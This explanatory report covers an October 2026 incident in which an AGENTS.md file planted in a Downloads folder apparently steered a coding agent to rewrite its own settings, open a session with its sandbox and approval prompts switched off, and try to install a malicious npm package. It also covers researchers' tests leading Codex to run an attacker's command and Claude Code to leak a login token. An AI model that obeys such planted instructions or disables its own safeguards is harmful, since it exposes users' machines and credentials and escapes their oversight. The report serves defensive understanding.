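# The planted Downloads file that tricked AI coding agents, October 2026

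## Coding agents, instruction files and prompt injection

On 22 October 2026 the security firm Forever Security reported that it had found a malicious text file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file, named AGENTS.md, contained instructions for an AI coding agent, a system that reads files, writes code and runs commands on a user's computer. An agent on that machine was following the instructions and was about to install known malware when Forever Security's product stopped the installation. No malicious code ran, according to the firm's paper, *Markdown Is the New Executable*. Forever Security researchers Gal Weizman and Omer Samet then tried similar files on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. They got Codex to run an attacker's command and Claude Code to give away its user's login token.

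### What a coding agent can do

A chatbot takes in text and returns text, so a bad answer can't affect a computer until a person acts on it. Codex and Claude Code are also built around a language model, but the software around the model gives it tools. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that the model could only respond with text without these tools, which let it edit files, run commands and search the web.

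Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix a project's failing tests (small programs that check whether the main program works as intended). Claude Code runs the tests, reads the error messages, searches for the relevant source files, opens them, changes the code and runs the tests again. The result of each step goes back into the model, which uses it to choose the next step. A one-sentence request can set off dozens of actions.

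The user starts the agent in a particular folder, usually the one that holds the software project. According to OpenAI's *Codex CLI*, Codex can read, change and run code in that folder. Claude Code can access the files in the folder and its subfolders, and it can run any command that its user could type at the command line. OpenAI (2026), describing how it runs Codex in-house, points out that a person used to have to do this kind of work directly. That person also served as a check, because they had at least seen the commands they typed.

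Coding agents routinely install npm packages, which are bundles of JavaScript code from the public npm registry. Programmers use these packages to avoid writing everything themselves. The malware in this case was an npm package, and malicious packages reach a computer the same way useful ones do.

Agents also hold credentials, such as login tokens. A login token keeps a user signed in, and it works for whoever holds it. Claude Code needs one because the model does not run on the user's computer, so the program sends requests over the internet to Anthropic. Markovic (2026) notes in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that every request carries the user's token. Anyone who can divert the requests therefore also gets the token.

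### What an instruction file is for

A coding agent starts each session more or less blank, so a developer who explained yesterday how to run the project's tests would have to explain it again today. To avoid this, the developer can put the explanation in an instruction file, a plain text file that the agent loads automatically and treats as guidance.

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* advises developers to put into the instruction file whatever they would otherwise have to re-explain. Its examples are routine instructions to run the tests before committing a change (recording it in the project's history), indent code by two spaces, and look for a certain kind of code in a certain folder. *Agent READMEs* (2025), a study of such files in open-source projects, describes one from a Python bioinformatics library that has just 21 lines, covering how to run commands, code style and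 the folder layout.

Codex, the code editor Cursor and several other agents use an instruction file named AGENTS.md. Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md, but Cornelißen (2026) reports in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* that since September 2026 Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md where there is no CLAUDE.md. The ending ".md" stands for Markdown, ordinary text with a few marks for headings and lists. A computer cannot run such a file as a program.

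At the start of a session, the agent looks for an AGENTS.md file in the project folder and adds its contents to the prompt, the text the model works from. According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), a paper on common mistakes in these files, the contents stay there for the whole session. The file takes effect even if the user never mentions it or doesn't know it exists.

Installing software is a normal subject for an instruction file, so an entry about packages is not in itself a warning sign. The samples in OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* include a preference for one installation tool over another and a rule that Codex should ask before adding new packages to a finished product.

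### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in material that an AI will read, so that the AI follows the attacker instead of its user. The attacker needs no access to the AI system. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview, and the model follows the instruction instead of treating it as text to be scored.

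David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 to warn security professionals against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. Databases had a similar weakness for years. An attacker could type a command in SQL, the language of many databases, into an ordinary field on a web page, and the database would execute it. Programmers fixed this with the parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from whatever the visitor types, so the database engine cannot interpret the entry as a command.

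Language models offer no such separation. A model receives a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and computes which token is likely to come next. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes the input as one continuous stream containing the developer's instructions, the user's request, any web pages the system has fetched and the model's own earlier reasoning. Developers use tags to mark where each passage comes from, such as the user or a tool. But the tags are part of the same stream, and how much weight the model gives them depends on its training. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes labels and delimiters as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

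Training helps, and OpenAI trains its models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones and to ignore injected commands, according to its *Understanding prompt injections*. Attackers have adapted. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that early attacks could succeed just by placing a direct order to AI agents in a Wikipedia article. The most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the kind of deception con artists use on people. One 2025 attack on ChatGPT was written as a friendly office email about restructuring, with a request for an employee's details included in a list of tasks. It succeeded in half of the test runs. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases would find few in such a message, and OpenAI compares detecting these attacks to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

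Opinions differ on how far prompt injection can be solved. David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate it the way parameterised queries dealt with SQL injection. He describes the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone without them exploits. OpenAI is more hopeful. It expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a human employee, but says such a model will not always be feasible or worth its cost. Both agree that designers should assume some attacks will succeed and limit what a misled system can do.

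That advice matters especially for coding agents. According to David C, an injection can do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the system's tools. In the recruiter's case, that means a bad candidate gets an interview. A coding agent's tools include the command line, so an injection could do as much harm as an attacker running commands directly.

### Sandboxes and approval prompts

Two kinds of control limit what a misled agent can do on a computer. A sandbox restricts which files and network connections a program can reach, and an approval prompt asks for the user's consent before the agent takes a risky step. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says that Codex works without interruption inside the sandbox and must ask when a task requires it to go beyond those limits. The restrictions also apply to other programs that Codex starts, such as package installers.

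According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's default settings give the commands it runs on a user's machine no network access and let them change files only in the current workspace. Fetching an npm package from the registry requires network access, so it should trigger an approval prompt under those settings.

The sandbox exists partly to reduce the number of approval prompts. Users who have to confirm every trivial command soon tire of it, which OpenAI calls approval fatigue, and tired users are a poor safeguard. Both companies have therefore begun to let software make some of the decisions. Codex users can switch on a second AI agent that reviews approval requests for them. In Claude Code's "auto" mode, a model checks most actions in the background and blocks those it classifies as risky, without asking the user. Recent versions start in this mode when a developer opens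 an interactive session at the command line. Users who want Claude Code to ask before it edits a file or runs a command can choose manual mode.

These controls depend on settings, which Codex keeps in a file on the same computer. According to Forever Security, the planted file led the agent to rewrite its own configuration before it went on to the malware.

### Why an ordinary download would not have worked

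The attack depended on the file's name. When Codex gathers its guidance, it loads only instruction files whose names are on a short list, so it would not have loaded the same text at the start of the session if the file had been called "invoice.txt". The popular version of the story is that AI agents obey whatever they find, and a reader who sees only the headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, could easily conclude that any downloaded file would have worked.

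An agent might still open such a file later if the user's task led there. It would then treat the text as material to work on, like the CV, and the model's training to distrust commands in such material might take effect. But it takes an AGENTS.md file as guidance from the start. Much of the research on prompt injection aims to make models rank instructions above data, which helps less when the attacker's text already counts as an instruction.

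Even then, an agent might not obey a file it has loaded. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as context that shapes the model's behaviour, and directs users who need a firm rule to the settings, which the program enforces whatever the model decides. Markovic reports that a short request to install a package is refused, and that Claude Code was much harder to fool than Codex.

The attack also required someone to start the agent in Downloads itself, so that the planted file could act as an instruction file. If the agent had been working in a project folder elsewhere on the disk, it would not have read the file. Codex also requires a trusted folder, which Downloads becomes once the user has worked there, according to Markovic. Developers normally know who wrote the instruction file in their own project, but Downloads, as Cornelißen remarks, is just where the browser saves files, not a project.

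## The file found on a customer's computer

### An alert about a known package

The case began with an alert from software that Forever Security sells to monitor AI agents on company computers. Partway through a session, the software blocked the installation of a package called function-color. Weizman and Samet consider such a block ordinary. Attackers have been putting malicious packages on npm for years, and security products routinely block known ones.

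A malicious package usually reaches a developer's computer through a project's code or through a dependency, a package that another package needs to work. Neither explained this install, so Weizman and Samet looked closer. They traced it to the customer's Downloads folder, where, as Cornelißen reports, the agent had started its session. There they found the AGENTS.md file, which contained the instruction to install function-color. The agent had not searched for malware or confused two package names.

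Forever Security does not name the agent in its description of the alert. Codex is the most likely candidate, because the researchers say the file targeted Codex, but other agents also read AGENTS.md. The alert probably came in the roughly three weeks before the firm published its paper on 22 October, because the firm's software already treated function-color as known malware and the press first reported on the campaign behind it on 30 September. The alert could be older if Forever Security knew about the package before others did.

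All accounts of the discovery go back to Forever Security, and the customer is anonymous. Cornelißen points out that the firm's post is also advertising, since the firm sells protection against the danger it describes. Other researchers had independently established that function-color was malicious, but the firm is the only source for the incident itself. To its credit, the firm says openly that it cannot explain how the file got there, which is the biggest gap in its account.

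### A long document with one bad section

The planted file was 13 KB, according to Markovic. That is roughly 2,000 words of English, far longer than the 21-line instruction file from the bioinformatics library. Almost all of it was padding, titled and written like routine engineering guidelines, with the harmful request near the end. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026), an article by the editors of VPNLab.io, adds that the file presented the installation as setting up tools before the agent began the user's task.

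*AGENTS.md in Downloads*, by the security engineer Marc David (2026), gives the most detailed description of the file's instructions to Codex. They directed Codex to change its own settings so that a small helper program would start whenever Codex did, and they tied the installation of the function-color package to that program. They also directed Codex to open a second session with the approval prompts and the sandbox switched off. Whoever wrote the instructions knew how Codex stores its settings and which controls stood in the way, details that a general appeal to any AI reading the file would not have needed.

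The file contained the package's name but not the malware, which the agent would have fetched from npm. A scanner checking the file for malicious code would therefore have found only text.

The file also had to look harmless to people. A user who opened it would have had to read pages of ordinary advice, nearly to the end of the file, before reaching the request. Even then, an entry about installing tools might not have stood out. Markovic reports that the file's length and mundane tone also helped it trick the agent.

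### What function-color does

The package belongs to a malware campaign that the security firms CloudSEK and Checkmarx documented and named MALFEX. Ahmed (2026) reported CloudSEK's findings on 30 September in *MALFEX npm Attack Spreads Windows RAT, Steals Discord and Browser Data*. A week later, The Hacker News' *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (2026) combined both firms' analyses. The firms believe one person published twelve packages, and they flagged eight of them as malicious.

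The eight packages infect a computer in three ways. Three of them install Overlord, a remote access trojan, which lets an attacker control the computer from afar. Another three work together to install a stealer called movinlike, which targets data from web browsers, the messaging services Discord and Telegram, and cryptocurrency wallets. A victim could lose saved passwords, accounts and money.

The remaining two are function-flag and function-color. Function-color contains no malware of its own, but it lists function-flag as a dependency, so anyone who installs it also gets function-flag. npm lets a package run a script during installation, and function-flag uses this to start a hidden routine. In the latest version, that routine is hidden behind a feature for drawing large letters out of ordinary characters. The routine downloads a Windows program from a server and runs it without showing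 a window. The program has the same file name as the standard Windows program for running JavaScript, so it would not look out of place in a list of running programs.

For the customer, this means installing the package would have been enough, even if neither the user nor the agent opened or used it afterwards.

The nature of the downloaded program is less clear. The Hacker News' later article, *MALFEX npm Package 'imgdecode' Hides Shellcode Loader in Windows Native Addon* (2026), describes it only as an unspecified next stage. Overlord and movinlike arrive through the other six packages, so a link to MALFEX doesn't establish what the program would have done to this customer. It might have taken over their Discord account or their computer, or done something else.

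Function-flag accounts for 37,419 of the 40,767 downloads, or about 92 per cent. The other seven packages had 3,348 downloads combined, so function-color had at most that many. The packages circulated widely, but the total doesn't measure how many computers they infected, because one developer may install a package many times, and automated services that copy or scan the npm registry add to the count.

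### How long the campaign went unnoticed

Forever Security says the campaign went unnoticed for roughly two years. In the SecurityWeek article *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, Arghire (2026) dates its start to August 2023, which would make it more than three years old when CloudSEK and Checkmarx exposed it. The Hacker News gives the start date as 6 August 2023.

The two figures may measure different things. Forever Security was interested in function-color, which depends on function-flag, and its "roughly two years" may refer to the age of that part of the campaign. The first version of function-flag appeared in July 2024, a little over two years before the exposure. The operator had started publishing packages in August 2023. This is a guess, based on the dates, at how the firm arrived at its figure.

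Other parts of the campaign were only days old. The three packages that deliver the stealer went up on 26 September 2026. npm removed two of them on 28 September, and the operator replaced them within two days. On 30 September the operator also uploaded a new package, imgdecode, which was still available on 17 October, with 979 downloads.

npm was slower with function-color. The Hacker News listed it as still available on 7 October, a week after the first press report. By 26 October, when Marc David checked the registry, only a security placeholder remained. If the alert did come in October, the agent may well have been asking for a package that npm was still handing out.

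The block worked because somebody had already identified function-color as malware. Security tools often learn about bad packages from published warnings called advisories, but eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that the advisories did not cover some of the MALFEX packages. A tool that relied on those advisories alone would have let those packages through.

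### Windows malware and a Mac tool

The Hacker News and Ahmed's article both say the MALFEX attack targets Windows. That does not fit Marc David's report that the planted file used a tool from Apple's macOS. The tool, which Windows does not have, starts jobs in the background, and Forever Security says it kept the installation outside Codex's control.

The customer was probably using a Mac, because the agent got as far as trying to install the package, and the file's own method for doing so works only on a Mac. But a coding agent that runs into an error reads the message and may try something else, so an agent on a Windows computer could conceivably have tried to install the package another way.

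On a Mac, function-color might have done little. npm works on both Windows and macOS, so the package would have installed and its script would probably have started. But the latest known version of function-flag downloads a Windows program, which macOS cannot normally run, so the likely result would have been a useless file on the disk. Forever Security ran the genuine package in a virtual machine, and if that machine was a Mac, the malware may also have started there without being able to finish.

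The customer was still at risk. Each version of function-flag fetched its program from a different location, and whoever controls such a server can usually change what it delivers. The installation script also runs with the user's permissions, so a later version could damage a Mac without any Windows program. Regardless of what function-color did, an agent that followed the whole file would have had altered settings and a second session running without its usual protections.

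Overlord can run on Macs, but that doesn't solve the puzzle, because function-color is not one of the packages known to install it. The Hacker News mentions a separate campaign that spreads Overlord to Mac users through a fake installer for the video-call program Zoom. That campaign resembles the work of a group with suspected links to North Korea. Overlord is open-source software that anyone can use, and nothing connects that campaign to MALFEX.

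### Who wrote it

Nobody has publicly identified the file's author. The obvious suspect is MALFEX's operator, who controls what the packages download and so stands to gain from each infection. CloudSEK thinks the operator speaks Portuguese because one of their project descriptions is in Portuguese, the time stamps on the code match a time zone used in Brazil, and the name and email address on their GitHub account contain a common Brazilian handle. CloudSEK adds that this evidence doesn't indicate who the intended victims were.

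Anyone could have found function-color on npm and put its name in the file, so the name alone is little evidence that MALFEX's operator wrote it. CloudSEK's account of how MALFEX spreads mentions npm and Discord but not instruction files for AI agents, so if the operator did write the file, the method was new for them.

The Mac tool is also some evidence that the operator did not plant the file. Someone who has spent years writing Windows malware would have little reason to deliver it by a method that works only on a Mac. Someone who had borrowed the package without studying it could more easily make that mistake. The file may also have been a test of whether an agent would obey, in which case it hardly mattered whether the malware worked. But a legitimate tester would not have needed real malware, since a harmless package would have answered the question just as well.

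On the published evidence, the operator could plausibly have written the planted file. Many software developers use Macs, and an attacker who wanted to reach them might have prepared the delivery before the malware was ready. The operator's quick replacements in September also show a willingness to improvise. Still, the mismatch is a reason to hesitate before treating the file as part of MALFEX.

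### How it arrived

According to Forever Security, nobody had put the file in the folder and nobody knew how it had got there. The firm later told the news site BleepingComputer that it could not determine how the file had arrived, as Marc David relays. Browsers normally keep a list of downloads, and both macOS and Windows can attach a record of origin to a downloaded file. Either those records were missing or they were not enough to identify the source.

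Forever Security suspects that the file came from a website. Its researchers showed that a web page can save a file of this kind to the Downloads folder without a click, and their account of the danger centers on that possibility. The paper's subtitle, "Attackers Are Dropping Agent Instructions Into Your Downloads Folder From the Web," goes further and presents this as already happening, which the customer's case does not establish. The firm found one file on one computer and saw an agent following it, but did not see a website deliver it.

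Files also end up in Downloads in more ordinary ways. People save email attachments and files from chat programs there, or unpack archives and forget about them. Many software projects now include an AGENTS.md file, so a user could have downloaded a copy along with something else and never noticed. Other programs can write to the folder too, including an AI agent working on a different task. Nobody remembered saving the file, but this is weak evidence against most of these explanations, because few people could account for everything in their Downloads folder.

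How the file reached the computer affects how widespread the danger might be. If a website planted it, the site's owner could have done the same to many other visitors, and unread copies may remain on their computers. If someone sent it to this customer, or it came bundled with a particular download, the case might be isolated. Forever Security has demonstrated the web route, but Marc David leaves open whether an attacker used it against this customer.

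## How a web page can put a file in the Downloads folder

Websites can start downloads and suggest file names, and most browsers then save the file without asking, so Forever Security did not need to break into a browser for its demonstration. Websites could put files in Downloads long before coding agents existed. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), a news overview by the anoni.net community, summarises the firm's argument as a combination of two behaviours that are each reasonable on their own: web pages can put files in Downloads, and agents trust the folder they are working in.

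### How a download starts

A website usually sends a browser something to display, such as text or a picture, but it can also label its reply as an attachment. *Content-Disposition in HTTP* (Reschke, 2011), the web standard for this label, specifies that the browser should then prompt the user to save the reply as a file. This is usually what happens when a customer clicks "Download invoice" on a phone company's site. A page can also start a download without such a click. Many sites that offer software do this, with a page telling the visitor that the download will begin in a few seconds.

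The label can include a name for the file. Without one, the invoice might arrive under a meaningless string of characters. But a name chosen by a stranger can do damage, so under Reschke's standard browsers should treat it as "advisory only". Under an older standard for email attachments, available in The RFC Archive, a mail program should make sure before using a suggested name that the new file won't overwrite an existing one or cause a security problem. It should also ignore any folder the sender has specified.

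Browsers take similar precautions, so a website can't put an instruction file straight into someone's software project. The file goes to the browser's download folder. Browsers allow the name AGENTS.md because it is an ordinary name for a text file. If the folder already contains an AGENTS.md, browsers normally add a number to the new file's name instead of replacing the existing file, and an agent would not load the renamed file as an instruction file.

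### Which browsers ask first

The 2011 standard calls for a prompt, but several popular browsers no longer show one. Marc David reports that BleepingComputer visited Forever Security's demonstration page and received an AGENTS.md file containing harmless text. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved files to Downloads without asking and showed a notification, while Brave prompted the user for approval. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* gives the same results but does not make clear who ran the test.

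BleepingComputer's check is independent confirmation that the download works, though not that anyone used this route against Forever Security's customer.

The browser makers' help pages mostly match the results of the check. Google's *Download a file* says that Chrome saves files to the Downloads folder unless the user has picked another one. An icon beside the address bar shows that a download is in progress, and a small list of recent files opens when the download finishes. Users can turn on a setting to choose a location for each file.

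Firefox used to ask what to do with each file. Mozilla's *How file downloads are handled in Firefox* explains that since version 98 the browser has saved files immediately and opened its Downloads panel to notify the user. Mozilla reasons that downloads are "usually intentional", so a second click is usually unnecessary. In a comment on gHacks' *Firefox will soon download files automatically instead of displaying a prompt*, one reader complained that bank, insurance and phone statements were all landing in Downloads without a prompt.

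Microsoft's *How to manage downloads in Microsoft Edge* (2023) contradicts BleepingComputer's result for Edge. It says that a pop-up window asks whether to save a file or cancel the download. It also describes a setting that turns this prompt on or off, so Microsoft may have changed the default since. BleepingComputer's test is three years newer, so it is better evidence of what Edge does now.

Brave asks users where to save each download, which seems to be more for convenience than security. How2Shout, a computer tutorial site, describes the prompt as a default setting that lets users choose a location. Users can also cancel the download there, so the prompt does protect them from unwanted files. But many people would rather not answer it every time, and It's FOSS's *How to Save Downloaded Files Automatically in Brave Browser* calls it an annoyance and explains how to turn it off. Brave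 then behaves roughly like Chrome.

Neither account of BleepingComputer's check mentions Safari, the browser that comes with every Mac. By default, Safari asks before a website downloads anything, according to 9to5Mac. Cult of Mac explains that Safari saves the answer for each site, so it asks again only when a new site offers a file. Apple's *Change Websites settings in Safari on Mac* lists downloads among the settings that users can change for each site.

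The customer was probably using a Mac, so they may have been browsing with Safari or, like many Mac owners, Chrome. Safari, on its default settings, would have asked them before letting a website they had never downloaded from save a file. Forever Security's statement that a website can save a file "with no click and no permission" is too general. It is true of Chrome, Edge and Firefox as most people have them set up, but Brave and Safari ask first unless the user has told them not to.

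### Why one unwanted file seemed harmless

Browser makers limit automatic downloads, mostly to stop nuisances such as a site filling someone's disk with junk. By default, Chrome asks for permission when a site tries to download several files in succession, according to the technology site How-To Geek. It does not ask about a single file, and this attack needs only one instruction file.

Another limit concerns frames, which many pages use to show content from another company, often an advertisement. *Intent to Implement and Ship* (2019), a notice from a developer on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, proposed a change for frames that the page's owner has placed under restrictions. Such a frame could start a download only after the visitor had done something like click on it. The plan did not cover downloads that the page itself starts.

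The notice's stated purpose was to prevent "malicious or abusive downloads." This is in some tension with Forever Security's remark that the web's ability to write to Downloads "has never mattered" until now. Browser developers had already considered some unrequested downloads a threat. They restricted the cases that looked worst but kept the basic ability because many legitimate sites depend on it.

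An episode from 2020 illustrates how little people worried about text files in particular. On a wide range of websites, Safari asked visitors to allow a download they had not requested. Lovejoy (2020), in *PSA*, traced the requests to a rogue advertisement in Google's advertising network, which many reputable sites use. He called the download "just a harmless text file" and said the annoying part was having to keep pressing Cancel. He advised readers to set Safari to refuse downloads from other sites, mainly to get rid of the alerts.

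Lovejoy was right to call the file "harmless" at the time, because a text file from a stranger could take up a little disk space and, at worst, mislead someone who read it. If coding agents had been common in 2020 and the file had been an AGENTS.md, whether it was harmless would have depended on its contents and on where people started their agents. The episode also shows that an unwanted file can come from an advertisement on a site the visitor has good reason to trust, so avoiding disreputable websites is only a partial defence.

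### How operating systems check downloaded programs

Browsers could save files with few restrictions because a separate set of checks applied when someone tried to run them. Forever Security's researchers point out that downloads were more dangerous when a downloaded file could run itself. Operating systems have since started requiring the user's approval before a downloaded file runs for the first time.

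On Windows, the browser labels downloaded files with the Mark of the Web, which records that they came from the internet. When the user tries to open a labelled program, a Windows feature called SmartScreen looks up the program's reputation and warns the user if it is unknown or known to be bad. Someone who has downloaded a game from an obscure site will typically have to click past a warning to play it.

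A Mac works much the same way. The browser marks the file as quarantined, and when the user first opens a program with that mark, a feature called Gatekeeper checks it. Gatekeeper looks for a valid signature from a developer known to Apple and for evidence that Apple has scanned the program for malware. If the program passes, macOS still asks the user to confirm before opening it. If it fails, macOS refuses to open it unless the user overrides the block. The warning that an app can't be opened is common enough that Apple's help page on Safari downloads covers it.

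Some browsers also treat programs differently from other files before saving them to disk. In its instructions, Google says users can save or discard a Windows program file, and advises them to discard it if they are unsure what it contains.

These protections are imperfect, since people do click past warnings. But they mean that a website can do little just by saving a malicious program to Downloads. The program doesn't run until somebody opens it, and even then the computer may show a warning.

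### Why the checks miss a text file

SmartScreen and Gatekeeper act when someone starts a program. A text file isn't a program, so a user can only open it in one, such as a text editor, which displays the words. A warning before that would make little sense. The browser may well have attached the same label to the text file that it would attach to a program, but the label has no effect unless some software checks for it.

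An agent loads an instruction file in the same way. The user installed and approved Codex long ago. When Codex starts in Downloads and finds an AGENTS.md, it reads the file much as a text editor would, an ordinary operation that the user's programs perform thousands of times a day. The operating system cannot detect that Codex will treat the text as guidance for its work. According to Markovic, Weizman and Samet note that the protections for downloaded programs do not apply to plain text.

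Office documents once posed a similar problem. Windows does not treat a Word file as a program, but the file can contain macros, which are small programs that run inside Word. Attackers used macros for years to install malware. Microsoft eventually made Office check the label itself, and Word now opens documents from the internet in a restricted view and blocks their macros by default. The label can therefore protect people from a file that is not a program if the software that reads the file checks the label and acts on it.

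The operating system's checks may also miss the malware itself, which the agent fetches separately. Command-line tools such as npm generally do not label downloads the way browsers do, so checks that depend on the label may never run. Antivirus programs and monitoring software can still intervene, as Forever Security's product did.

The title of the firm's paper, *Markdown Is the New Executable*, fairly describes what can happen once an agent has read the file. But a malicious program carries out the same steps on every computer it was built for, while an AGENTS.md is just a text file if the computer's user doesn't use a coding agent.

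### When an agent does the browsing

In Chrome, Edge and Firefox, the notification is the only sign that a file has arrived. Mozilla justifies dropping the prompt by assuming that the person wanted the file, in which case the panel reminds them where it went. A person who did not want the file can see its name and delete it, but they have to delete the file itself. Google and Mozilla both explain that removing an entry from the browser's download history leaves the file on the computer.

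Even a user who notices the download notification might not react. A file called AGENTS.md looks no more alarming than a PDF, and a developer may assume it belongs to something they downloaded earlier.

The notification doesn't help if nobody sees it. Forever Security points out that people increasingly hand browsing to AI agents and walk away. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare the prices of a dozen web hosting companies and then goes to lunch. One of the sites saves an AGENTS.md file, and the notification appears on the unattended screen and disappears. The agent may not notice the download either, because its task is to read prices. A week later the user starts a coding agent in Downloads to tidy up the folder, and that agent loads the file. The two agents can be different products from different companies.

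By then the browser may have little record of the download. Apple says Safari removes items from its downloads list after one day by default but leaves the files in place.

The risk depends on which browser the agent uses. Forever Security says a sizeable share of the agent sessions it monitors open a real browser. If that browser runs on the user's computer with its usual settings, downloads go to the user's Downloads folder. Some agents use a browser on their maker's servers, or one that keeps downloads in a temporary folder. In those cases, an unwanted file would not reach the folder where the user later starts a coding agent.

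Browsers that ask before saving a file should protect better against this, because they save nothing without approval. But an agent that can click on web pages may also be able to answer the browser's prompt. If it treats the prompt as another obstacle to reaching the prices, it may approve the download itself.

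## Why an agent obeys an instruction file

A planted file in Downloads has no effect until the agent's software loads it into the prompt and the model acts on it. The software loads files according to fixed rules, which OpenAI and Anthropic publish. It is harder to predict whether the model will comply, because that depends on its training and on the wording of the file's requests.

### What Codex loads

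Codex gathers its instruction files once, when a session starts. According to OpenAI, it begins with a personal file in its settings folder that holds the user's preferences for all projects. It then works down from the current project's top folder to the folder where the user started Codex, taking at most one file from each. The top folder is usually the one where Git, the program most developers use to record a project's history, keeps its records.

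Codex joins the files into one text in that order, so the file nearest the user's starting point comes last. If two files disagree, the later one takes precedence. In OpenAI's example, a project's payments service has its own file, which replaces the project's usual test command with a different one.

A cautious user might write in their personal file that Codex must always ask before installing anything. But an AGENTS.md planted in Downloads would come after that file, so it would take precedence if it contradicted the user's rule.

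Downloads is not normally a Git project, and when Codex can't find a project, it checks for instruction files only in the folder it started in. A planted AGENTS.md therefore affects a session started in Downloads, but not one started in a subfolder, such as a project the user has unpacked there. The planted file also fit within Codex's default limit of 32 KB for instruction files, which is more than twice the file's size.

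### What Claude Code loads

Claude Code searches more widely. According to Anthropic, it loads the CLAUDE.md file from the folder where the user starts it and from every folder above that one. A company-wide file comes first, then the user's personal file, then the project's files from the top folder down. No file formally overrides another, and if two conflict, the model may follow either.

Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md file from a subfolder when the model reads or edits something else in that subfolder, rather than at startup. Suppose a user starts Claude Code in their home folder and asks for a summary of a contract in their Downloads folder. When the model opens the contract, Claude Code also loads any CLAUDE.md in Downloads.

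Until September 2026, Claude Code read an AGENTS.md file only if something else directed it to, such as a CLAUDE.md that imported it. *I don't want AGENTS.md* (Sarajčić, 2026) quotes the 18 September announcement of the change.

The change saves developers from keeping two files. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 popular and active software projects, found that 6,006 had at least one of the two files in their top folder. Of those, 2,566 had only an AGENTS.md, which Claude Code would not have read before the change. Sarajčić opposes the shared file altogether, arguing in part that rules that every agent must follow belong in software that can enforce them.

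By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the starting folder or any folder above it. It then loads every AGENTS.md in those folders. Cornelißen points out that an AGENTS.md planted in Downloads therefore also reaches a Claude Code session started in a subfolder. The user's personal CLAUDE.md doesn't prevent this, because Claude Code ignores it when checking whether a CLAUDE.md exists. If the subfolder is an unpacked project with its own CLAUDE.md, Claude Code would not load the planted AGENTS.md.

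In *Claude Code*, an article from the week after the announcement, Cornelißen (2026) found that the feature did not work for users who had switched off telemetry, the usage data that Claude Code sends to Anthropic. Anthropic removed that limit a few versions later. In an interactive session, Claude Code displays a line naming the AGENTS.md it has loaded, so an attentive user might notice an unfamiliar file.

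A current version of Claude Code could therefore have loaded the customer's planted file too. But the file's instructions were about Codex's settings, and Forever Security's researchers wrote a separate CLAUDE.md for their test on Claude Code.

### What it means to trust a folder

According to Markovic's account of Forever Security's findings, Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a trusted folder. OpenAI's guide to AGENTS.md does not mention trust, but OpenAI describes a similar condition for other files. According to its *Configuration Reference*, Codex loads a project's own settings only when the user trusts the project. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* applies the same condition to a project's hooks, commands that run automatically at set points in a session. Without this condition, a stranger's project could change how Codex behaves as soon as someone opened it.

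Forever Security considers this kind of trust reasonable in an ordinary project. The user sees the instruction file the first time they work in the folder, checks it, and relies on it from then on. But the trust attaches to the folder, so it also covers files that arrive later. Someone who used Codex in June to rename photos in Downloads has made Downloads a trusted folder. If an AGENTS.md arrives there in October, Codex will follow it even if the user has never looked at it.

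Forever Security argues that people expect their folders to stay as they left them, and that Downloads is the only one a website can change on its own. This overstates the safety of ordinary projects a little. A developer who fetches colleagues' latest changes may get a new version of the instruction file with them. Based on the census, anyone who copies a popular open-source project has about a one in four chance of getting an instruction file written by strangers. Many developers probably start their agent without reading the file. Still, a project under Git keeps a record of who changed the file and when, and Downloads doesn't.

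Anthropic also uses a file's location to judge who wrote it. An instruction file can import other files, and Claude Code asks for approval the first time a project's file imports one from outside the user's working folder. Anthropic says this protects users from files that other people add to a shared project. In ordinary sessions, Claude Code does not ask about imports in the user's personal instruction file, because the user wrote it. Location is a fair guide to authorship in both cases, but it is not a fair guide for files in the Downloads folder.

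### How models rank instructions

Once the software has loaded a file, the model has to reconcile it with everything else in the prompt. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls its method for this the Chain of Command. Instructions can come from OpenAI, developers building on its models, and users. Each instruction has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should prioritize the one with more authority.

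Material that an agent comes across during a task has the least authority. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 rules, summarises the order as platform, developer, user and guideline, with untrusted data ignored by default. The first version of the rules, which thezvi quotes with approval in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, listed file attachments and tool outputs as untrusted and required the model to treat any instructions in them as information.

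Companies teach models this ranking through examples. In a typical example, a developer instructs the model to keep a password secret, and a web page contains an instruction to reveal it. Training rewards the model for keeping the secret. After many examples like this, the model tends to favour the higher-ranking source in new situations too.

To apply the ranking, the model needs to know where each passage came from. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of the text that coding agents send to their models, explains that each message has a role indicating on whose behalf it is sent. Anthropic's software delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message. *IH-Benchmark and the Instruction Hierarchy Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) says that Codex does the same with each AGENTS.md, while files the model opens as it works count as tool output and rank lowest.

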